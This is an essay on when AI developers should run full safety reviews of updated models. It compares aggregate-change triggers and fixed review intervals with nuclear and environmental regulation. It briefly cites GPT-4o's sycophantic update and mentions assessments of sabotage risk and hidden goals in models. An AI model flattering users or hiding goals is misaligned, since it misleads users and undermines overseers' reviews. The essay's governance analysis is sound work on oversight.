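An AI developer could use a plan of this kind during a full review. The developer might ask evaluators to approve a year of routine fine-tuning, provided that no hazard score rises by more than 10 points and the refusal rate stays above 97%. The evaluators would examine the range of versions those limits allow in advance, somewhat as METR did when it considered incremental successors to GPT-5. The plan would be less reliable for AI than for a device with one narrow task. For example, a list of planned changes would probably have missed some of Claude Fable 5.2's new robot skills.

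### Nuclear plants

One US nuclear rule lets small increases in risk accumulate, and separate guidance covers how to keep track of them. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a plant owner change a reactor or its procedures without approval unless the change meets one of eight criteria or requires an amendment to the technical specifications in the plant's licence. Four of the criteria concern "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction.

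The rule dates from 1962 and was once stricter. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a revision, quotes the earlier version, which required an owner to get approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Taken literally, this allowed no increase without approval, so unapproved increases couldn't add up. The revision gave owners more freedom but made it possible for unapproved increases to accumulate.

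Under 10 CFR 50.59, owners compare each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which for this purpose includes the changes they have made since its last formal update. The reference therefore moves with every change, and in this respect the rule is a previous-version trigger.

Before the revision took effect, the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed this problem in *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman. The letter describes the staff's plan to count an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used no more than 10% of the margin between the plant's calculated value and the regulatory guideline value. Graham Wallis, a committee member, objected that a succession of such changes would eventually reduce the margin to effectively zero. If each change uses 10% of the remaining margin, ten changes leave 35% of the original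 margin, and 22 leave less than 10%.

Other members replied that the guideline value limited the total, so enough margin would remain. Defenders of capability thresholds make the same argument. Wallis answered that engineers had kept a distance from the limit because their predictions were uncertain, and he had heard no argument that the uncertainty had shrunk. His point applies at least as strongly to AI, where tests often understate what a model can do. A model just below a threshold may satisfy the rule but leave no margin for that error.

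Wallis also expected owners to adapt to whatever the NRC allowed. The industry's trade association had already proposed counting an increase of up to 10% in an accident's estimated frequency as minimal. Ten increases of 10% in a row would make the accident about 2.6 times as frequent.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes for which an owner does ask permission and supports the request with a risk analysis. In it, the NRC sorts requests mainly by how much they would raise core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core:

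- Below 10^-6 a year, the NRC will consider the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is high.
- Between 10^-6 and 10^-5, it will consider the change only if the owner can show that the total is below 10^-4.
- Above 10^-5, it would not normally consider the change.

Suppose an owner makes ten requests, each adding 9 × 10^-7 a year to the plant's risk. All ten fall in the lowest group, but together they add 9 × 10^-6. A single request of that size would be near the top of the middle group, and the owner would have to show that the plant's total risk was acceptable. Two more requests of the same size would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^-5, an increase the NRC would not normally consider in a single request.

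The guide deals with this through records. Ideally, the plant's risk model already includes the effects of past requests. For any it leaves out, the owner should report the calculated change in risk, the equipment affected and any promises made to justify the change, so that NRC staff can see the total. But the guide sets no separate limit on accumulated change, so a plant with a core damage frequency of 2 × 10^-5 could quadruple it and still be below the 10^-4 level. The guide also describes its numerical boundaries as approximate, and owners follow it voluntarily.

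The guide has stricter requirements when an owner submits several changes together. The owner should assess them separately and as a group, and shouldn't offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event with a reduction in risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. If the owner later alters part of an approved package, it should check whether the whole package is still acceptable. An AI rule could adopt both ideas. Better refusal of biological questions shouldn't offset a gain in hacking ability, and a developer that removes a safeguard should reopen any review that relied on it.

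Under 10 CFR 50.59, owners must also write down why each change didn't need approval. They keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. This would be a good model for AI developers, but 24 months is too long. A company with monthly updates could release 24 versions before a regulator saw the first summary, so quarterly reports would make more sense.

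The NRC is giving plant owners more freedom to make changes. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that in June 2026 the NRC endorsed an industry method as an alternative to the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a further proposal from July. Owners could use core damage frequency and similar measures to show that a change brings no more than a minimal increase in risk, and could make more low-risk changes without approval. The NRC's chairman hoped the commission would consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal could make accumulated risk easier to calculate, because more changes would have a numerical risk estimate. But NRC staff would check fewer changes in advance, so someone would have to add up the risk afterwards.

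### Objections to measuring total change

AI developers have no measure of risk as well developed as core damage frequency. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, though they can't calculate the effect of a badly run organisation. Nobody can list all the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model and estimate how likely each one is, so equal gains in score may add very different amounts of danger.

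This objection would be decisive against using total change to decide whether a model is safe, but it is weaker against using it to decide when to look more closely. A ton of nitrogen oxides also does more harm in some places than in others, but regulators can still use tons to choose which projects to examine. A measure that is too sensitive leads to unnecessary reviews, while one that isn't sensitive enough may let a dangerous change go unexamined, so developers also need other kinds of evidence to decide when to review.

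Saturation is easier to deal with, as long as the developer switches to a harder test well before the reference version nears full marks. In Epoch AI's index, tests whose scores rise steeply with capability separate models well for a short time and then saturate, while tests whose scores rise more gradually are useful over a wider range. The gradual tests are better suited to a trigger that may have to cover a year of updates.

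Developers also have reasons to manipulate the results, because they want high scores for marketing but small increases for the trigger. A company could run the launch tests with its best scaffolding and the trigger tests with plain scaffolding. The gap can be large, as it was between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. One remedy is to forbid a company from using a lower score for the trigger than it publishes for the same model and test. Private questions from an outside evaluator would also help, because the developer couldn't choose tests on which it expected scores to stay flat.

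A company might instead time its releases to stay just under the limit. If the limit is 5 points, it could release a version 4.9 points above the last reviewed one. This does little to weaken a trigger based on total change, because a further gain of 0.1 points brings a full review.

Resetting the count is a more serious way to cheat. A company could rename an updated model and claim it has no earlier version, or commission a narrow review just before a large improvement. The rule should therefore count changes to the weights and the system built around them, whatever the product is called, and a review should reset only the measurements it covered. A cybersecurity review, for example, wouldn't restart the count for biological risks.

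Some harmful changes don't affect any test score. GPT-4o became sycophantic while its automated test results were generally good, so a trigger based on those tests would not have prompted a full review. Adding a sycophancy test would catch that fault next time, but not one that nobody has thought to test for. Under the nuclear rule, a plant owner needs approval for a change that could create a different type of accident from any in the safety analysis, even if its estimated frequency is tiny. An AI developer could similarly require a full review when an update gives a model a new kind of power, such as making payments, or when users report a serious harm that the last review didn't consider.

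Scaffolding built by other companies is the hardest case, because it can make a model more capable without any update from the developer. The developer could retest its current model every few months with the best public scaffolding and compare the results with those from its last full review. If the gain reaches the limit, a full review is due, even though there is no release to delay. The developer of a closed model can restrict risky uses during the review, but if the weights are public, it can only warn people.

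Retesting would still miss scaffolding that a business keeps private. The business knows what its system can do but may not know what the developer reviewed. Developers could publish the tools, memory and effort settings used in the last full review, so that customers can tell when their systems go well beyond them.

### One score, several scores or a count

A developer can apply the limit to one overall score, to a separate score for each hazard or to the number of updates.

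| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 5 points on a general capability index | Simple, and outsiders can check it if the scores are public | A large gain in one dangerous skill can disappear in the average |
| Per hazard | 10 points on any one of five tests, for cyberattacks, biology and so on | Closer to the harms that matter | More tests to maintain and more false alarms |
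| Count | Every fourth update | Needs no measure of capability or danger | Treats a trivial fix like a large advance |

Suppose a single score is the average of five hazard tests. If a model gains 20 points in hacking and nothing elsewhere, the average rises by only 4 points, which is below a 5-point limit. The gain would exceed a separate 10-point limit for hacking. This difference matters for models like Claude Mythos Preview, which had a jump in exploit development.

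Using separate tests makes false alarms more likely. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a change above its limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Before ordering a full review, staff can rerun the test that exceeded its limit with more questions. The rule should fix the number of reruns in advance so that staff don't repeat the test until they get the result they want.

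Requiring a full review after a set number of updates avoids the problems of measuring change. Among OpenAI's eight record-setting releases, reviewing every fourth one would have selected GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro, the same two that the 5-point trigger selected. The match is partly luck, because counting GPT-5.1, which isn't among the eight, would move the reviews to GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 and leave GPT-5.5 Pro without one. Counting the smaller models OpenAI released over the same period would bring reviews sooner.

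A company could also avoid a limit on the number of updates by packing twelve changes into three large releases. Limits on the size of the change would catch that, which is a good reason to use both. Per-hazard limits would be the main trigger for full review, and the count would guarantee one after, say, ten updates, even if no test result had changed. Corrections that don't change the weights, tools or safeguards could be exempt from the count, provided the developer records why each one qualifies.

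## Full review at fixed intervals

A developer can also order full reviews on set dates, regardless of what it has released since the last one. This approach, called periodic re-baselining, doesn't require measuring how much a model has changed, and it can find faults that no update caused. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in one of its scheduled reports that it had left its bioweapon filters off in contractors' conversations for eleven months. But if development speeds up and the interval stays the same, models can change more between reviews. At the recent pace, the length of task that the best models can complete nearly triples in six months.

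### Keeping the standard in place

Each full review sets a new reference version, but the standard that reviewers apply, such as a minimum refusal rate, should stay fixed unless someone openly decides to change it. If reviewers only ask whether a model is much worse than the last one they reviewed, small declines can add up across full reviews just as they can across light checks.

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests at its first full review and loses 1 percentage point every six months. Reviewers accept a fall of up to 2 points since the last review, so they approve the model every time, and after five years it refuses 88%. If they also enforce a fixed minimum of 96%, the model fails after 18 months, when it reaches 95%.

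Fisheries scientists had drifted in this way, according to Daniel Pauly's 1995 article on shifting baselines. Each generation could correctly measure the decline since the start of its career while the profession lost sight of the total. Recovery targets were also based on stocks that earlier fishing had already reduced. Pauly wanted scientists to use old accounts more. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna tangling in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. A biologist who had never seen tuna there might not realize they had disappeared.

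AI companies have better records than fisheries, but their staff change quickly, and someone hired this year may regard this year's model as normal. Reviewers could guard against this by comparing each model with a version from several years ago as well as with the last reviewed one.

Sometimes there are good reasons to change the standard. Anthropic revised two of its capability thresholds between its Risk Reports of February and August 2026. In May it changed the one for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. In July it settled an ambiguity in the one for automated AI research, deciding that a model would not cross it if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if that progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company published both changes, but a reader who compares its February and August conclusions can't easily separate changes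 in the models from changes in the thresholds. Judging the newest model against both the old and new thresholds would solve this.

The threshold for automated research uses a fixed baseline, which helps protect against gradual drift. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. If the company compared each year with the one before, a rate of progress that rose by 30% a year would never count as doubling. Against the fixed baseline, it passes double in the third year (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

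### Choosing the interval

If an ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over an interval of m months. The table uses a doubling time of four months for METR's time horizon and a gain of 14 points a year on Epoch's index.

| Time between full reviews | Growth in time horizon | Gain on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3.5 points |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 7 points |
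| 12 months | 8 times | 14 points |
| 24 months | 64 times | 28 points |

A developer can also choose the interval based on how much growth in the time horizon it will accept between reviews. To keep that growth below 50%, it would need a full review about every ten weeks. If the doubling time fell to three months, the time horizon could grow by a factor of 4 in a six-month interval, instead of 2.8.

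These figures describe the trend in the best models, and a single developer can improve much faster for a while. If DeepSeek had fully reviewed V3 at its release and scheduled the next review for six months later, R1, which scored 6.6 points higher than V3, would have been in use for about five months before that review. On average, a dangerous change that arrives at a random time goes unreviewed for half the interval.

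The rule also has to define when the interval starts and ends. If a review takes a month and the six months run from the end of one review to the start of the next, the results arrive seven months apart.

Shorter intervals reduce the wait but cost more. As a rough model, suppose a full review costs R, and each month's releases introduce problems that cause harm worth H a month until the next review finds them. An interval of m months then costs R/m a month in reviews and, on average, H × m/2 a month in harm. The total is lowest when

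m = √(2R/H).

Nobody can estimate H well enough to calculate m this way, but the formula shows how the interval should change with H. If H becomes four times as large, because models are more dangerous or have more users, the best interval is half as long. A company that keeps the same interval for years is therefore probably reviewing too often at the beginning or too rarely at the end.

### Anthropic's experience with deadlines

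Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it has published its intervals and its failures to meet them. After missing its three-month deadline by three days, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Anthropic also admitted that its first policy defined the interval ambiguously. It judged that none of its lapses posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models.

Some critics thought the 2024 policy was weaker than the one it replaced. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with vaguer descriptions. The longer interval was a smaller part of the dispute. Anthropic's reason for it was sound, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability even if staff run it often.

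However, models can now improve more in the same six months. Between reviews, METR's time horizon would grow 1.8-fold on the slower trend, where it doubles about every seven months, and 2.8-fold on the four-month trend. Anthropic has also dropped the fourfold limit on effective compute that used to trigger an earlier review, so the fixed interval matters more than it did in 2024.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, the first under its current policy, assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Anthropic rated the risks of sabotage by its own models and of help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible." It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from novel weapons as low but very uncertain. It concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop and release models outweighed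 these risks.

Anthropic published the second report on 14 August. It had introduced the new policy on 24 February, so the first report under that policy came out no earlier than that date, and the second met the six-month limit with at least ten days to spare. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the second report is 186 pages long and describes an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

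It also corrected the first report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the eleven-month gap in the filters, which the February report had missed. As a result, Anthropic changed a February rating from very low to low. Comparing model versions would not have revealed the gap, because the fault was in how the company applied its safeguards. But one scheduled review had also missed it, and it lasted nearly twice the maximum interval between reports.

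Outside reviewers have criticised the evidence in the reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published on 8 May, found that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding or tools. The next report was more than five months away, so even a correct forecast would have expired well before it.

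Both reports also draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. In February, the company listed that experience among its reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous hidden goals, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses a similar argument for newer models. The argument is reasonable if the earlier models were safe, but if staff overlooked a fault in one of them, a similar model may share it. In August, Anthropic also considered how it had trained the models and the results of its alignment tests, and it acknowledged that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

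A periodic report is slightly out of date when it appears. Anthropic's August report covers the situation as of 15 July, a coverage date Anthropic introduced so that staff could write a more thorough report without adding last-minute changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi comments that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but "now it seems like quite a while".

Independent review adds delay. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of one section on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. On the four-month doubling trend, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7 in that period. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but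 it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

### Nuclear plants and environmental programmes

Many countries require a full safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends this interval in its 2013 guide to periodic safety reviews, partly because the cumulative effects of modifications could make a plant less safe. Equipment also ages, experienced staff leave, and scientists learn more about hazards such as earthquakes. Reviewers examine 14 aspects of safety, from the condition of the equipment to emergency planning, and then consider the results together.

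These reviews also compare the plant with current standards, so an old reactor can fall short even if it still works as its designers intended. The standards usually rise with each generation, unlike the baseline in Pauly's fisheries, which fell.

These reviews have led to substantial work. In February 2021 the French nuclear regulator set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond 40 years. The operator, EDF, had to bring their safety closer to that of much newer designs. The improvements included equipment to contain and cool a molten core after a severe accident and extra cooling for spent-fuel pools. An operator that only checked each modification against the existing plant would have had no reason to make these improvements.

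The United States doesn't require these ten-yearly reviews. When the NRC wrote its rules on renewing reactor licences in the 1990s, it argued that its continuing supervision already kept plants acceptably safe. It stations inspectors permanently at each plant, studies new safety problems as they arise, and can order improvements without waiting for a scheduled date. A ten-yearly review could therefore repeat work the NRC already does. Before ordering an improvement, the NRC must normally show that it would substantially increase protection and justify its cost, unless the plant needs it to be adequately safe.

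After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an NRC task force recommended a partial exception, in which plant owners would reassess earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. The NRC eventually chose an ongoing process for assessing new information about natural hazards instead. An ongoing process can respond sooner than a review every ten years, but it depends on the regulator having enough staff and information to notice what has changed. Most AI companies have no equivalent of a resident inspector, so the argument for skipping periodic reviews is weaker for them.

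American environmental law sets a shorter interval for assessments that cover a whole programme, such as oil leasing across a region. Under a 2023 amendment to the National Environmental Policy Act, officials considering individual projects can rely on such an assessment for five years without further review, unless substantial new circumstances or information bear on its conclusions. After five years, they must re-evaluate the analysis and its assumptions before relying on it again.

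The penalty for missing the date is the most useful part of this rule for AI. When Anthropic finished its tests three days late, nothing in the policy stopped it from relying on the previous results. Under an expiry rule, a developer that missed its deadline could no longer use the old review to justify giving a new update only a light check. The five-year rule is weaker in another respect, because the agency that wrote the assessment also decides whether it is still valid.

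### Reviewing the developer

Some proposals would make the company, rather than each model, the main subject of review. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Laws often use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models to cover, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is becoming a poor guide as developers get more of their gains from other methods. They suggest covering companies based on characteristics such as very high spending on AI research. Regulators could then examine how a company protects its models from theft, uses them internally and manages its research risks, whether or not it plans a release.

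Reviewing at fixed intervals largely removes the need to decide when an update is big enough to review. A company can't avoid scrutiny by dividing its work into smaller releases, because the review covers all of them. It also covers dangers that a review before each release would miss, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters and the unreleased model in the August report, which Anthropic calls Model 2. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

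The main objection is that even a well-run company can release a dangerous model. An inspector who checked OpenAI's procedures a month before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o might have been satisfied. A spending threshold also misses developers that produce capable models cheaply, for example by further training a model whose weights are public. A rule that applies to companies would probably still have to require tests of particular models.

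A draft US law written by Anthropic combines the two. *Politico* obtained the confidential draft, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno describes it in *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess a company and its most advanced models. The company could pay them, but the payment couldn't depend on their findings. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Because the 72 hours start only then, the time between assessments would usually matter much more for how soon the department learned of a risk.

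### Combining a calendar with total change

A developer can order a full review at fixed intervals and also whenever an aggregate-change trigger is met. Using both helps because a scheduled review can come too late when a model improves suddenly, and the trigger won't be met if the tests fail to detect a change.

The table compares the options over a year of monthly updates, with a six-month review interval and a 10-point limit on total change. Each full review happens before release and restarts the six months, and the reviewed version becomes the new reference. The points measure the largest change in any released version from the last fully reviewed one.

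| What happens during the year | Calendar only | Total change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of 1 point a month | Reviews at updates 6 and 12; 5 points | Review at update 10; 9 points | Reviews at updates 6 and 12; 5 points |
| The same, but update 3 gains 12 points | Reviews at updates 6 and 12; 16 points | Review at update 3; 9 points | Reviews at updates 3 and 9; 5 points |
| Safeguards weaken, but the tests show no change | Reviews at updates 6 and 12 | No reviews | Reviews at updates 6 and 12 |

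In the second case, the combined rule requires no more reviews than the calendar alone, but the first review happens three months earlier. In the third, the calendar helps only if the full review includes more than the tests that already missed the problem, so reviewers should be free to choose new tests and examine how people are using the model.

Adding fixed review dates to a point limit may require few extra reviews when models are improving quickly. With a 5-point limit, OpenAI would have fully reviewed GPT-5.3 Codex before its release on 5 February 2026, two days before a six-month review of GPT-5 would have been due. The limit would next have required a review of GPT-5.5 Pro in April, well before the new six-month deadline, so the fixed dates would have added no reviews over this period. With fixed dates alone, GPT-5.5 Pro would not have been reviewed until August, more than three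 months after its release.

Feng and colleagues suggested expert reviews every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. They note that in medicine, each clinical trial already restarts the count of permitted errors. A full review of an AI model could do the same, but the light checks after it still have to be good enough to rely on until the next one.

Suppose a developer accepts a 10% chance of wrongly passing any bad update between two full reviews. If it makes six updates in that time, one a month, each light check can have an error rate of about 1.7%. Over two years, or 24 updates, the rate would have to be about 0.4%, which would require much larger tests. An interval of about two years may be reasonable for software that does one medical task for a stable group of patients. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the time horizon would grow to 64 times its original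 length in two years if it kept doubling every four months. Their developer would need a much shorter interval, with a total-change trigger to bring the review forward if progress was faster than expected.
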